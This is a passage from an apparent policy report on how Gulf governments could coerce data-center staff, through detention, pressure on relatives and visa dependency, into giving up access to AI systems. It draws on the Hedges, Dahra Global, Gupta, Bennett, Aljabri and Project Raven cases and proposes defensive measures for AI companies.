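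Other prisoners from a close ally have waited much longer. The British businessmen Ryan Cornelius and Charles Ridley came home this month after 18 years. ABC News reports that their release followed efforts by Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband, who made the case a personal priority, and a special envoy, Alistair Burt. The British government had published the rules for such a post in July, in *UK Envoy for Complex Consular Detentions* (2026). The envoy takes on cases that the foreign secretary refers, and a minister's answer in the UK Parliament's *British Nationals Abroad* (2026) confirms that the rules don't exclude dual nationals. The envoy could therefore help a British-Emirati engineer if the foreign secretary refers her case.

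Detainees from countries with less influence can expect less help from their governments. Human Rights Watch reports that Samuel Peter Oyay, a South Sudanese political commentator, had spent a year in an Emirati prison without charge by the end of September. Many technicians in a Gulf data center come from countries that depend on the UAE for jobs and remittances, and their governments may be reluctant to protest if they are detained.

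By Hedges's account, the interrogators asked for the documents during his first six weeks in detention, before any British official had seen him, so diplomacy came too late to prevent the demand. A detained engineer could hand over a password on the first evening, and her government could not undo the disclosure even if it eventually secured her release.

### Would it work on an engineer?

Hedges had no access to what his interrogators reportedly wanted, but a system administrator might, so coercion could get more from an administrator. Under pressure, Hedges said what he thought his interrogators wanted to hear, including a military rank that doesn't exist in MI6. If an administrator gives up a password, the interrogator can find out within a minute whether it works and continue the questioning if it doesn't.

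Hedges was also an obvious target because he was asking about security policy in a country where a court sentenced a well-known human rights activist to ten years in prison in the same month as his arrest. The engineers at the Abu Dhabi campus are working on a project the government badly wants, so officials have less reason to suspect them and more to lose by arresting one.

An engineer's routine work could still look similar to what Hedges described, though. In the video, he said he had tried to learn from people at a government-owned company, for example, which new technologies it was considering and what it saw as security threats. An engineer from Cisco or Nvidia would ask Khazna the same things in an ordinary planning meeting. Many contractors also work for more than one company, which a hostile prosecutor could describe as having two identities. An official who wanted a pretext to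 question an engineer could probably find one in her notes.

An administrator's best protection is that her employer would notice she was missing and could shut down her accounts. Hedges' mother knew about his arrest immediately, but she had no accounts to shut down. Anyone who wanted to use an administrator would therefore have to release her before her next shift.

It is hard to say whether a few hours would be enough. Hedges held out for about six weeks before he signed the confession, and he doesn't say in any of his accounts that he agreed to steal anything. But he says the accusation he was denying was false, whereas an engineer would be withholding information she had. She might also give in sooner because she expected to keep living in the country, possibly under an exit ban.

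If she did agree, newspapers would not carry a story like his. The public knows about the request to Hedges because he came home without carrying it out and was willing to talk.

As those two calls to his mother show, a message from a missing engineer saying that she has the flu doesn't prove that she is at home. After an unexplained absence, the company could keep her access suspended until a colleague has spoken to her in person and in private, preferably outside the country. British diplomats never managed to speak privately with Hedges during those first months, but a company can invite its employee to a meeting in London. If she can't get on the plane, the company will know that something is wrong.

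## Foreign professionals detained in Qatar

Matthew Hedges was a student, so he had no employer to step in for him. Data center workers do, but three cases from Qatar give them little reason to assume that a company doing business in the country can get them out of trouble. The detainees worked for a defense contractor, a large Indian IT company and the state airline, and there is no public evidence that any of these employers got an employee released.

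Qatar reportedly suspected these employees of corruption, or of leaking information or taking it without permission. Nothing public suggests that anyone coerced them into stealing for Qatar.

### The eight men at Dahra Global

Dahra Global Technologies and Consultancy Services was registered in Oman and trained Qatar's armed forces. Eight of its employees were Indian Navy veterans, seven of them officers and one a sailor. The Wire reports that the company was advising the Qatari government on buying submarines. Indian Newslink's *Qatar commutes death sentence of Indian Navy veterans* reports that the managing director, Purnendu Tiwari, had received an award from India's president, which the Indian embassy said recognized his work building up Qatar's navy.

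Qatar arrested all eight on August 30, 2022, and held them in solitary confinement for several months before their trial. EastMojo (2022) reported that nearly three months after the arrests, India was still asking for further consular access, although Qatari authorities had let some relatives visit.

Qatar has never published the charges. Al Jazeera's *Indians jailed for spying on Qatar for Israel* cites an Indian news outlet's report that Qatar told India it had evidence the men passed intelligence to Israel. The intelligence supposedly concerned the submarine program and its Italian-made vessels, which could evade detection. Neither government has confirmed this.

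The men's employer closed its Doha branch in May 2023, while their trial was still going on, according to DW's *Qatar releases 8 ex-navy Indians detained on spy charges* (2024). The company's 75 other Indian employees (the figure may include the eight men) had to leave by May 31. The News Minute reports that they received severance pay but had their visas canceled. The authorities had also detained and then released the company's Omani owner, Khamis Al-Ajmi.

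On October 26, 2023, a Doha court sentenced all eight to death. JURIST's *Qatar court sentences eight Indians to death on unconfirmed charges* (2023) noted that the judgment was not public. India appealed, and its ambassador met the men in prison on December 3, according to IANS's *Indian Ambassador in Qatar met 8 ex-Navy personnel on death row*. On December 28, the appeal court replaced the death sentences with prison terms, including life for some of the men. JURIST's *Qatar court commutes death sentences of eight India ex-navy officers* (2023) reported that the ambassador and the men's relatives were in court for the decision.

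The emir of Qatar pardoned all eight former Indian Navy personnel in February 2024, and seven of them flew home on February 12, more than 17 months after their arrest. India's foreign secretary said Prime Minister Narendra Modi had personally supervised the case, according to Udayavani's *PM Modi ‘personally supervised’ case for release 8 ex-Indian Navy personnel*. Modi then went to Doha and thanked the emir.

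*Transcript of Special Briefing by Foreign Secretary* (2024), the Indian foreign ministry's record of a briefing on the trip, mentions India's agreement the previous week to buy 7.5 million metric tons of Qatari gas a year for 20 years. The foreign secretary did not connect the gas with the detainees' release, and the timing doesn't prove that anyone traded one for the other. But India clearly had the emir's attention in a way that a smaller customer might not.

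### Why Purnendu Tiwari stayed behind

At that briefing, the foreign secretary said India was gratified to have the eight men back, but only seven had returned. Tiwari was still in Doha under a travel ban connected with Dahra's finances. The ministry's spokesman said only that Tiwari had "certain requirements to fulfill", according to IANS's *8th Indian in Qatar to return after fulfilling 'certain requirements'*.

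The emir had pardoned the men for espionage alone, as people familiar with the matter told ThePrint's *Pardoned in espionage case, Indian naval veteran now jailed in Qatar* (2026). Tiwari faced at least two other cases, and much of the public argument about him comes from confusing them:

| Case | Accusation | Result for Tiwari |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Unpublished, reportedly passing intelligence to Israel | Death sentence in October 2023, prison term that December, pardon in February 2024 |
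| Defense contracts | Criminal conspiracy and money laundering | Prison from December 2025, ruling against him by Qatar's Court of Cassation in February 2026 |
| Complaint by Dahra's owner | Financial wrongdoing at the company | Acquittal on March 12, 2026 |

His sister has cited the March acquittal as proof that Qatar is holding an innocent man. India's foreign ministry replied that the acquittal has nothing to do with the sentence he is serving.

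Much more is publicly known about the defense contracts case than about the espionage case. Mishra (2025), in *Prison begins for ex-Indian Navy officer in Qatar*, used court records to report that the trial court found Tiwari had stayed in contact with a Qatari defense official, obtained information about tenders from him, and helped move illicit money through intermediaries. The court sentenced Tiwari to three years for conspiracy and three for money laundering, followed by deportation. The official also went to prison.

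The trial court ordered the defendants to repay public money and pay fines. They jointly owe a total of about QAR 158 million ($43 million) plus €66 million. Tiwari seems unlikely to be able to pay even a small share, and it's unclear whether Qatar would let him leave after his sentence with the debt unpaid.

Tiwari's family says he was doing ordinary business when he asked about tender dates, technical specifications and the status of approvals, and when he chased late payments from the armed forces. A company selling cooling equipment to Humain, which is state-owned, would have to ask the same questions. But the court also relied on financial audits, intercepted communications and money transfers, so the conviction doesn't show that Qatar imprisons people for asking about a tender.

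According to NewsX, Tiwari's relatives also say that the case grew out of the one for which the emir pardoned him, and that police made him sign an admission in solitary confinement. Nobody has independently confirmed the claim about the admission. The claim about the case's origin may have some basis, because one of ThePrint's anonymous sources said the authorities were already investigating Tiwari before the inquiry grew to include espionage and the other seven men. If the source is right, the pardon ended the later part of the investigation and left the earlier part open.

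As an employer, Dahra did Tiwari more harm than good. Its owner filed the complaint that led to the third case, and India's foreign ministry says the Court of Cassation sentenced the owner alongside Tiwari in the second. Each man had a reason to blame the other. According to Firstpost, Tiwari's sister says he was the technical managing director and the owner controlled the finances. The court records describe Tiwari as the former chief executive. A manager who joins a Gulf contractor would be wise to keep, outside the country, a copy of the document that sets out who can approve payments.

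Indian diplomats have visited Tiwari in prison several times, and India has asked Qatar to pardon him again. He was still in detention on November 20, 2026, when India's foreign ministry said he had recently been in the hospital and that it was asking Qatar about his condition, according to IANS's *India in touch with Qatar authorities to ascertain well-being of naval veteran* (2026). A psychiatrist in Doha had diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder a year earlier.

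A series of separate cases can prevent someone from leaving Qatar even without an espionage charge. Ranald Crook, a British engineer, couldn't leave for almost eight years because former business associates kept obtaining travel bans against him. Each time he won in court, he faced a new case, as Arab News' *Think hard before working in Qatar* reported.

### Amit Gupta

As one of India's largest IT companies, Tech Mahindra was much better able than Dahra to look after its staff. Amit Gupta, its regional head for Qatar and Kuwait, had lived in Qatar since 2013. His family says Qatari State Security officers took him away on January 1, 2025, while he was out for a meal.

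His family told reporters that he spent the first 48 hours without food or water, according to PTC News. The Express Tribune's *Qatar arrests Indian IT engineer over suspected data theft, espionage* (2025) reports that his parents also said he had been in solitary confinement since his arrest. Neither claim has been independently confirmed.

It is still unclear what Qatar suspected him of. In March 2025, his relatives mentioned a possible accusation of data theft in ThePrint's *Tech Mahindra region head detained in Qatar since January*, and many newspapers reported it as the reason for his detention. But sources in ThePrint's *Tech Mahindra top executive arrested in Qatar faces charges of alleged corruption* said the authorities were investigating corruption and had not yet filed charges. The family rejected the reports of data theft. No public account identifies any data he supposedly took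 or who owned it, so his case is weak evidence of how Qatar treats people who handle sensitive information.

The Indian embassy said on March 22 that it was in regular contact with Gupta's family, his lawyer and the Qatari authorities about an "ongoing investigation", according to News On AIR's *Indian Embassy Assists Amit Gupta Amid Detention in Qatar* (2025). Its diplomats got access to him on March 28, 86 days after his arrest, as Deccan Chronicle's *Indian Detained in Qatar Since 3 Months* reported. Tech Mahindra said it was supporting the family and coordinating with authorities in both countries.

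The public record of Gupta's detention stops after a few months, even though he was a senior manager at a well-known company and his family had appealed to the prime minister's office. There appears to be no public report of a charge, a trial or a release since then. He may have gone home quietly, since families often stop talking to the press when a case is close to a settlement, or he may still be in custody.

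His detention would also have been a problem for his customers, because IT service companies often hold their customers' passwords and network plans. If a security agency holds such a manager for 86 days, his company can't know what he has told the agency, and it may be reluctant to worry its customers by telling them. An AI company could require its landlord and suppliers to report within hours when the authorities detain anyone who knows about its systems, whatever the reason for the arrest. It could then change the passwords without deciding whether the person was guilty of anything.

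### Marc Bennett

Marc Bennett was a British travel executive who had held senior jobs at Tui and Thomas Cook. State-owned Qatar Airways made him vice president of its subsidiary Discover Qatar in 2017, according to TTG. He resigned in 2019. Some accounts say he left for a Saudi employer, but Travel Weekly's *Widow speaks out over death of ex-Thomas Cook and Tui director* says he was still considering the job. Saudi Arabia and three other countries had cut ties with Qatar in 2017 and were still blockading it, so moving to a Saudi employer was much more sensitive than an ordinary job change.

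In October 2019, officers arrested Bennett at the Qatar Airways offices after allegations that he had emailed confidential documents without permission. They blindfolded and handcuffed him and took him to a state security detention center, according to The Week's *Brit found hanged in Doha hotel ‘tortured by Qatar police’*, which summarizes a Times of London investigation. They held him there for three weeks without charge. He later told people that his captors had stripped him, turned high-pressure hoses on him, slammed him against walls and kept him from sleeping.

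The authorities released Bennett but wouldn't let him leave the country. He stayed in a Doha hotel, afraid that they would arrest him again, and died there by hanging at Christmas, ten weeks after his arrest.

Qatar recorded Bennett's death as a suicide. According to Travel Gossip, it told the British Foreign Office in a note that security police had seen him "in good health" and that the security service was not responsible for an "individual act". A British coroner found "no specific evidence of suicidal intent", which casts doubt on Qatar's explanation, but did not find that someone killed him. The account of torture comes from what Bennett told others before he died. The United Nations has separately reported credible allegations of ill-treatment at the same detention center, which makes his account more believable.

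Qatar Airways called Bennett a valued former colleague who had left with its best wishes, and it helped pay for his family's travel and for bringing his body home. "Left with its best wishes" is a strange way to describe him, since officers had arrested him at the airline's offices over its documents. It isn't clear who first reported him, but the state owned the airline, so he had little reason to expect it to side with him against State Security.

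The Foreign Office said it had supported Bennett's family and urged Qatar to investigate the allegations thoroughly, according to City A.M.'s *Qatar urged to investigate allegations of torture*. The Foreign Office's public statements don't mention any visit to him during his three weeks in custody or the roughly seven weeks he spent at the hotel. Qatar did not answer The Times' questions when the newspaper published its investigation in September 2022.

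Bennett had resigned, so he had no current employer with a duty to help him. An engineer who leaves Khazna for Humain would be in a similar position, taking technical knowledge from one Gulf government's company to another's. Employees often make the mistake of copying a few work files before they leave, and companies elsewhere usually respond with a lawyer's letter. The safest course would be to return every device, get a written receipt, and fly home before announcing the next job. An American operator could also keep former staff on its emergency plan until they have left the country.

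### What contractors and governments can do

Contractors at a Gulf data center range from firms like Dahra, which has one important customer, to firms like Tech Mahindra, which can survive losing the country's business. A cabling company that gets most of its work from Khazna is much more like Dahra. If State Security detains one of its technicians and the company protests publicly, it could lose its main customer, and its other employees could lose their jobs. American cloud companies have more influence because the host governments want their investment, but they may not use it to help another company's employee.

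An AI company could keep its own fund outside the Gulf to pay for lawyers and support the families of detained workers. The fund could be open to everyone with unescorted access, regardless of who employs them. This would not have freed Tiwari, but a contractor's technician would at least know that his family could pay the rent if he was jailed after refusing a demand.

A contractor's closure can also create a security problem. Dahra's staff had to leave within weeks, and a data center that lost its cooling contractor that quickly would need replacements immediately. The operator would be under pressure to skip some of the screening, and the new company might be one that the host state preferred. There's no sign that Qatar closed Dahra to replace its staff. An operator can still prepare by screening a second contractor in advance, which would also help if the first went bankrupt.

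Governments' results depended heavily on how important each case became. India got eight death sentences overturned and seven of the men home after its prime minister took charge, but Indian officials took almost three months to see Gupta. More than 800,000 Indians live in Qatar and about 750 are in its jails, according to Udayavani, so most of these prisoners can't expect the prime minister's attention.

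Tiwari's case is a reason to ask for a list of every open investigation and travel ban before accepting a pardon. India may have known about the other inquiries and reasonably decided to bring seven men home rather than wait for all eight. But an American company negotiating an engineer's release should find out what a pardon covers before telling her family that she is coming home.

These cases suggest that Qatar treats leaks very seriously, which might partly reassure an AI company. An engineer considering selling model weights to a third country would have good reason to fear the police. But the information in the Dahra and Bennett cases concerned the Qatari military and a Qatari state company, so they don't show how hard Qatar would work to protect an American company's secrets, especially from Qatari officials.

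Severe punishment for leaks can also make it dangerous to report coercion. If an official asked an engineer to copy a file, she would want to send her employer proof, perhaps an access log or a screenshot of the message. But if the log belonged to a state-owned landlord, she would be emailing confidential documents abroad without permission, much like what Bennett was accused of. The AI company should agree with the landlord in writing which records staff may send to it abroad. It should also tell staff that they can report a threat in person, without bringing any documents.

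## Pressure through relatives

Gulf police cannot reach a worker who has flown home, but they may be able to reach the worker's relatives. An Emirati engineer's parents and siblings are citizens and will probably stay in the country. A foreign engineer's spouse and children can live there only while the engineer's permit is valid. Many guards and technicians have families in South Asia who live on their wages.

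A government can pressure someone who works in another country through relatives who are its citizens. This weakens one of the better safeguards for a Saudi site, a second team that watches the alarms from abroad. The Saudi police can pressure an analyst in Seattle, whom they can't detain, by detaining her brother in Riyadh.

### Saad Aljabri's children

Saad Aljabri was a senior Saudi intelligence official and a longtime aide to Prince Mohammed bin Nayef, whom Mohammed bin Salman ousted as heir to the throne in June 2017 (Reuters, 2021). Aljabri had already left the kingdom, and he settled in Canada.

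His daughter Sarah, 17, and his son Omar, 18, were still in Riyadh. On June 21, 2017, they were about to fly to the United States to study in Boston when airport officers stopped Sarah for "security reasons". Omar reportedly refused to go without her. Most of what is known about the next four years comes from Human Rights Watch (2021), which reviewed court papers and text messages and interviewed a relative.

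Aljabri texted Mohammed bin Salman to ask him to lift the children's travel ban. In September the crown prince replied that he wanted to solve the children's problem, but that there was a "very sensitive file" concerning bin Nayef. He told Aljabri to return the next day to discuss it, and threatened an Interpol filing if he didn't. These messages are in American court filings, so the link between the ban and the demand for Aljabri's return doesn't depend only on the family's word.

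Aljabri stayed abroad, and Saudi Arabia took corruption charges against him to Interpol, which dismissed them in July 2018, partly because it saw political motives. Saudi authorities froze his children's bank accounts and questioned them about their father. In March 2020, according to the relative, a State Security official summoned the two children and pressed them to persuade the family to come home. A week later the official led the officers who arrested the children, and for about ten months the family didn't know where they were.

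Aljabri sued the crown prince in an American court in August 2020, alleging that the prince had sent a team to Canada to kill him. That month, Saudi officials summoned Aljabri's son-in-law to a meeting and detained him. In September prosecutors charged Omar and Sarah with money laundering and with trying to "escape" the kingdom, which apparently meant the flight to Boston. A court sentenced Omar to nine years and Sarah to six and a half.

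The Saudi government treats this as an ordinary criminal case. A Saudi official told Reuters that the convictions "were upheld on appeal", and Riyadh denies interfering in the legal process, according to the Daily Times version of the story. According to the charge sheet, the siblings received 200,000 riyals (about $53,000). The family says relatives and friends gave them the money to live on because the state had frozen their accounts. Neither they nor their lawyer knew about the appeal hearing until the crown prince's American lawyer mentioned it in a court filing.

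Dawn's *The legal war between the Saudis and their former spymaster* reports that the American government raised the children's detention and trial with senior Saudi officials. In March 2026, six years after the arrests, the campaign group SANAD was still calling for their release in *Six Years Since the Arrest of Sarah and Omar Al-Jabri*. If counted from her arrest, Sarah's prison term would have ended in September 2026, but there appears to be no public report on whether she is free. A six-year travel ban follows the sentence, so she might not be able to see her parents until 2032.

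The pressure evidently didn't bring Aljabri back, but this is weak evidence that an engineer would hold out too. Aljabri could expect prison if he returned, whereas an administrator asked to copy a file might hope that nobody would find out.

### Relatives of Emirati dissidents

The UAE's measures against relatives are mostly less dramatic, and some would be easier to use on an ordinary employee. Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2019) documents the treatment of relatives of eight dissidents, some in prison and some abroad. The government had taken citizenship from 19 relatives of two of the dissidents. At least 30 relatives of six dissidents were under travel bans, including women over 90 and children, and 22 relatives of three couldn't renew their identity documents. Without valid documents, a person in the UAE can't work legally or get a driver's license.

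Three people also said that relatives had found jobs with private companies but soon lost them, and that the employers gave state security as the reason.

One activist abroad said officials had offered to let a relative in the UAE renew her ID if she spied for them. This is the closest parallel to an offer a data center worker might receive, because the relative was not a dissident herself and the reward was a routine document. But the account is secondhand and anonymous, and it doesn't say whom she was supposed to spy on.

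The UAE has also used its terrorism list, adding four exiled dissidents in 2021, including Ahmed al-Nuaimi. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), the UAE had banned al-Nuaimi's son, who had quadriplegia, from travel since at least 2014. The son died in an Emirati hospital in November 2021, after nine years apart from his father.

In January 2025 the cabinet added 11 people and eight companies to the UAE's terrorism list. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that at least nine of the 11 were dissidents or their relatives, and that only two had ever been convicted or accused of a terrorist offense. MENA Rights Group identifies three, including one prisoner's son-in-law, as relatives or associates of political prisoners who face no charge themselves. One of the companies belongs to al-Nuaimi's daughter and teaches Arabic to children in Britain.

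Anyone in the UAE who communicates with a listed person risks life in prison. One man on the list said his mother and sisters had stopped answering the phone. Some of those listed think the government wants to force them to return.

The government gives a different reason. *UAE places 19 individuals, entities on its Local Terrorist List* (2025), from the state news agency WAM, cites links to the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the UAE bans as terrorist. The purpose was to disrupt networks that finance terrorism, according to The National's *UAE adds 11 people and eight entities to terror list* (2025). The government has not published any evidence against a children's language club. When UN experts asked about the 2021 listings, the government didn't answer within the 60-day deadline, according to the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders. The financing explanation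 also doesn't cover the earlier travel bans on grandmothers and schoolchildren.

### A spouse and children on the worker's permit

Ordinary immigration law exposes foreign workers' families to pressure, even without an accusation of terrorism. The employer sponsors the worker, who sponsors the spouse and children in much the same way.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the permit lets a worker bring | Spouse, unmarried daughters and sons under 25, if the worker earns AED 4,000 a month, or AED 3,000 plus accommodation | Wife and children under 18; older children need their own permits |
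| When the worker's permit ends | The sponsor must cancel the family's visas | The family must leave when the worker makes a final exit |
| Permits without an employer | Golden visa holders can get ten-year permits for spouse, children and parents | Premium residency covers spouse, children and parents |

The UAE government (2026) says that dependants have six months to get a new permit after theirs ends. *UAE*, by the law firm Erickson Immigration Group, lists 180 days for highly skilled professionals and for golden and green visa holders and their families, but only 60 days for people on normal residency. A lawyer quoted by Gulf News describes the grace period as discretionary.

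The difference matters to a family with children in school. If an engineer loses her permit on January 10, a 180-day period ends on July 9, roughly the end of the school year, while a 60-day period ends on March 11. The Law Reporters' *UAE Law Ties Family Residency to Sponsor’s Status* warns families not to count on staying for the rest of the year. The children can stay if the other parent has an independent visa and takes over as sponsor, according to the business directory HiDubai. An official could also begin applying pressure fairly gently, by offering a few more months as a favor and then asking for favors in return.

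The UAE's *Cabinet Resolution of 2022 Issuing the Executive Regulations of Federal Law* (2022) allows an order to deport a foreigner to include foreign relatives in that person's care. The authority can allow up to three months to settle affairs in the country, but the worker must provide a guarantee.

Housing and banking depend on the same permit. The resolution requires a sponsor to provide adequate housing, so a worker whose house comes with the job can lose the home and the right to sponsor the family at once. The UAE government's *General provisions for the residence visa* states that a residence visa also entitles people to open a bank account and register their children in schools.

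In Saudi Arabia, the residence regulations published by the research program GLMM put a worker's wife and younger children on the worker's permit. When the worker leaves for good, they have to leave too. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, dependants' unpaid fines suspend the exit visa until someone pays them, and school enrollment and rental contracts can complicate it. A family may therefore be required to leave while it is still unable to. The family must leave even if the worker dies, according to Ajel News' *Saudi Passports Authority clarifies procedures for families of deceased expatriates*.

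Foreign workers in Saudi Arabia also pay a monthly fee for each dependant. Arab News' *Expats must pay dependents’ fees before Iqama renewal or re-entry visa* (2017) reported that the government planned to raise the fee to 400 riyals by 2020, and that workers had to pay it before renewing a permit or getting an exit and re-entry visa. At that rate, a worker with a spouse and three children would pay 19,200 riyals a year, or about $5,100. An engineer can afford this, but if a technician falls behind, the state has another reason to refuse a visa.

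Saudi banks must close a foreigner's account on final exit and freeze it if the residence permit lapses. The central bank's rule, *Non-Saudi Natural Persons* (SAMA, 2019), allows 90 days after the permit expires before the freeze. The newer summary in *Interior Ministry’s approval is required to open bank accounts for expatriates* (Saudi Gazette, 2025) does not mention this delay. The account could be frozen while a family still needs it to pay for the move.

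If the holder of a UAE golden visa dies, the relatives can stay in the country until their own permits expire. The visa gives the family less protection against the government, which can cancel it.

An American engineer probably wouldn't commit a serious crime against her employer to spare her family this disruption. A family that has lived in Abu Dhabi for 20 years and has no home elsewhere would find it much harder to refuse an official's request.

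### Families who live on the wages

Under the UAE's salary rule, a data center's engineers can bring their families, but many of its cleaners and guards earn too little. A technician who earns AED 3,200 and has a bed in a company dormitory might meet the salary requirement but not the housing one. These workers' families stay in their home countries, where Gulf immigration officers have no authority over them.

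The state can still cancel a technician's permit, which would cut off the money he sends his family. An official could threaten this without mentioning the family or even knowing that the technician has one.

Employers can relieve this form of pressure more easily than any other. For a technician earning AED 3,500 a month, a promise of six months' pay amounts to AED 21,000, or about $5,700, far less than the price of one advanced AI chip. The technician has to hear the promise before the official reaches him, and he has to believe the company will still answer his calls after he has lost his job.

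### Why an employer would miss it

Companies screen staff by checking criminal records, references and sometimes credit, and by watching for warning signs such as debts, grievances or sudden wealth. These checks can miss an administrator whose mother is under threat, because she may have a clean record, no debts and the same opinions as when the company hired her. Saudi agents paid employees at Twitter, and payments leave a trail for investigators. A threat to a brother's passport involves no payment, so it leaves no trace in the employee's bank account.

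Pressure on a relative may also leave no paperwork. The families that Human Rights Watch interviewed in 2019 were told of travel bans at the airport, only verbally, and none could get an official document ordering the measures. Even an employer who looked into an employee's relatives could easily find no record of it.

Asking employees about their families does little to show who is especially vulnerable to pressure. An operator might have 200 skilled staff, 20 of them Emirati. Presumably all 20 have relatives in the country. If half of the 180 foreigners have brought their families, then 110 employees would report relatives in the country, and most of the other 90 probably support someone in their home country. The answers would also make a useful list for an official who wanted to know whom to threaten.

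The company must then rely on the employee to report the threat, and she may have good reasons not to. In January 2021, Saudi State Security summoned the lawyer for Aljabri's children, along with his brother and sister. The lawyer reportedly admitted to contact with family members abroad, and soon afterward all three were unable to travel and had their assets frozen. An employee who knew of such a case would think hard before reporting a threat to an office in California.

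She might trust the landlord's security office even less, because a 2003 Emirati law allows the state security agency to place its own offices inside semi-governmental companies. It isn't clear whether Khazna counts as one, but someone who is frightened for her mother won't want to take the chance that it does.

### What reporting and relocation can do

A reporting channel is useful if it reaches someone outside the host state who can immediately suspend the employee's access, change the keys and check what else happened that week. Once the employee can no longer do what the official wants, he has less reason to keep threatening her family, although he might still punish them for her refusal.

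The company could also let anyone give up sensitive access without stating a reason or losing pay. An employee could then get out of a dangerous position without accusing the government of anything. Some people would use this because they were tired of night shifts, which would help hide those who were under pressure.

A company hotline cannot lift a travel ban or get an employee's brother out of prison. An honest company would tell staff this in advance. Otherwise, an employee might report a threat believing that the company can protect her parents, without understanding the risk.

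Relocation works well for a foreign worker's spouse and children, who can stay in Texas from the start or leave the Gulf at the first sign of trouble. Saudi Arabia has made this easier by letting workers renew permits for family members who are abroad, according to The Express Tribune's *Saudi Arabia announces new policy for 'Iqama' renewal*. In the UAE, most permits lapse after 180 consecutive days outside the country, so a family that wants to keep the option of returning has to visit within that time.

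A company that wants to move an employee's relatives out of the country has to do so early, because a travel ban may already be in place by the time anyone makes a threat. Officers stopped Sarah Aljabri at the airport shortly after her father's patron lost power, before anyone had made a demand.

Relocation does little to protect relatives who are citizens. No employer is going to move all of an engineer's parents, siblings, cousins and in-laws to Canada, and most of them wouldn't want to go. After some of Aljabri's family left Saudi Arabia, the authorities detained as many as 40 other relatives and associates, by one family member's estimate.

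### From dissidents to technicians

The families in these cases were all those of dissidents, political prisoners or a fallen official. Aljabri knew state secrets and had served the crown prince's rival. The Emirati exiles had challenged the government or were related to people who had. Nobody has documented a Gulf government threatening a technician's family to get into a computer system. Ahmed al-Doush's imprisonment shows that an ordinary professional can be jailed in a political case, but nothing published connects his imprisonment to his employer's data.

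Governments that punish critics' families are trying to silence opposition. A cooling engineer isn't opposing anyone, which is a strong reason to doubt that her family would be treated the same way. An agency would have to want something specific from the data center and know that she could get it.

The UAE government could easily find an employee's relatives. In 2017 it moved responsibility for passports, identity cards and foreigners' residence permits from the Interior Ministry to a new authority, headed by a senior national security official with Dubai's state security chief as his deputy. The authority's officials held families' records and could refuse to renew their documents.

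The agency would also have to prefer threatening relatives to the alternatives. If the engineer lives in Abu Dhabi, the agency can threaten her directly, and at a company like Khazna it may only have to ask her superiors. Threatening relatives makes more sense when the engineer is abroad and has access that nobody on site has. An administrator in Texas with parents in Dubai may be more exposed to this kind of pressure than an American colleague who works in Abu Dhabi and has no family there.

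Finally, the government would have to accept the consequences if she revealed the threat. The UAE needs American chips, and a threat to the parents of an American company's employee would be hard to explain as counterterrorism. But Saudi Arabia has kept Aljabri's children in prison for years despite American complaints, so its leaders will accept some diplomatic damage when they care enough about the result. It is unclear whether they would care that much about a copy of an AI model, but they would be more likely to if they came to see such models as a matter of national security, as the American government already does.

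## Project Raven: an Emirati company takes over an American team

The UAE has already moved a team of American security specialists from an American employer to an Emirati one, mainly through a new contract and better pay. The team worked in Abu Dhabi on Project Raven, a hacking program for Emirati intelligence that Reuters exposed in January 2019. In 2021, three of its managers admitted under oath to conduct that American prosecutors had charged as two criminal conspiracies. There is no public sign that anyone threatened them into it.

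### CyberPoint's team in Abu Dhabi

CyberPoint, a Maryland cybersecurity company, worked for an Emirati government agency from about 2009. It needed licenses from the US State Department because American law treats some hacking help for a foreign government as a military export. Many of the staff on its Raven contract had worked in American intelligence. *First Amended Complaint* (Alhathloul, 2023) puts the program at about 40 Americans and $34 million a year. Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, is suing three managers and DarkMatter, the company that took over the program. She alleges that they hacked her phone.

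Lori Stroud left the National Security Agency (NSA), which does America's electronic spying, and joined the program in 2014. She told Reuters that recruits first heard a "Purple briefing", which presented the job as defending the UAE against cyberattacks, and then a "Black briefing", which revealed that the team hacked people for Emirati intelligence. Alhathloul's complaint describes the same two briefings. By the second briefing, a recruit had probably already quit her old job and moved to Abu Dhabi.

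It is unclear how much of this the licenses allowed. Alhathloul's lawyers argue that the licenses covered only defensive work. But the statement of facts in the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with the three managers describes hacking services that the team could lawfully provide if it followed the license terms. The last version of those terms, from 2014, barred the team from targeting Americans or anyone in the United States.

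### The move to DarkMatter

Former staff told Reuters that by late 2015, Emirati officials had become uncomfortable with foreigners controlling a core security program. Between December 2015 and February 2016, the government moved the work to DarkMatter, an Emirati competitor of CyberPoint. The Justice Department did not name either company, but the US Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* does.

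DarkMatter didn't have enough hacking expertise, so it offered CyberPoint's managers more money. Three of them, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, agreed in October 2015 to join. CyberPoint ended their employment on December 31, at their request or the UAE's, and they returned to the same building in January. The rest of the team could join DarkMatter or go home, and Reuters reported that at least eight people left. The three managers recruited among their old colleagues, promising generally higher pay and a bigger operations budget.

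| | CyberPoint, until the end of 2015 | DarkMatter, from January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | American company with State Department licenses | Emirati company with no American license |
| Customer | Emirati government agency | The same agency, then its successor |
| Workplace | Secure building in the UAE | The same building, terminals and computer systems |
| Limits on targeting Americans | Written into the license terms | A policy against hacking devices in the United States, by the managers' account |
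| Managers' pay | Lower | Higher |

For two months, CyberPoint and DarkMatter employees worked side by side. CyberPoint repeatedly told its staff not to share restricted information with DarkMatter employees, but the three managers kept using that information and got CyberPoint employees to reveal details of the work, even though some protested. It must have been hard for those employees to refuse, since the people asking had been managers at their company a few weeks earlier.

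CyberPoint had also warned the three, orally and in writing, that they would need their own license to do the same work for DarkMatter. They never got one, and didn't get a second legal opinion on the advice. The warnings were right, but CyberPoint evidently couldn't lock its former managers out of a building and computers that served the Emirati government.

It became hard to tell who the Americans were working for. Gericke (2025), in his answer to Alhathloul's lawsuit, describes DarkMatter employees as seconded, or lent, to the UAE government. Immergut (2025), the federal judge in the case, writes in *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* that they kept DarkMatter email addresses and benefits throughout. Baier took orders directly from the Emirati agency. The same arrangement could go unnoticed on a data center's staff list, which would show which company pays a technician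 but not who assigns his work.

### What the three managers admitted

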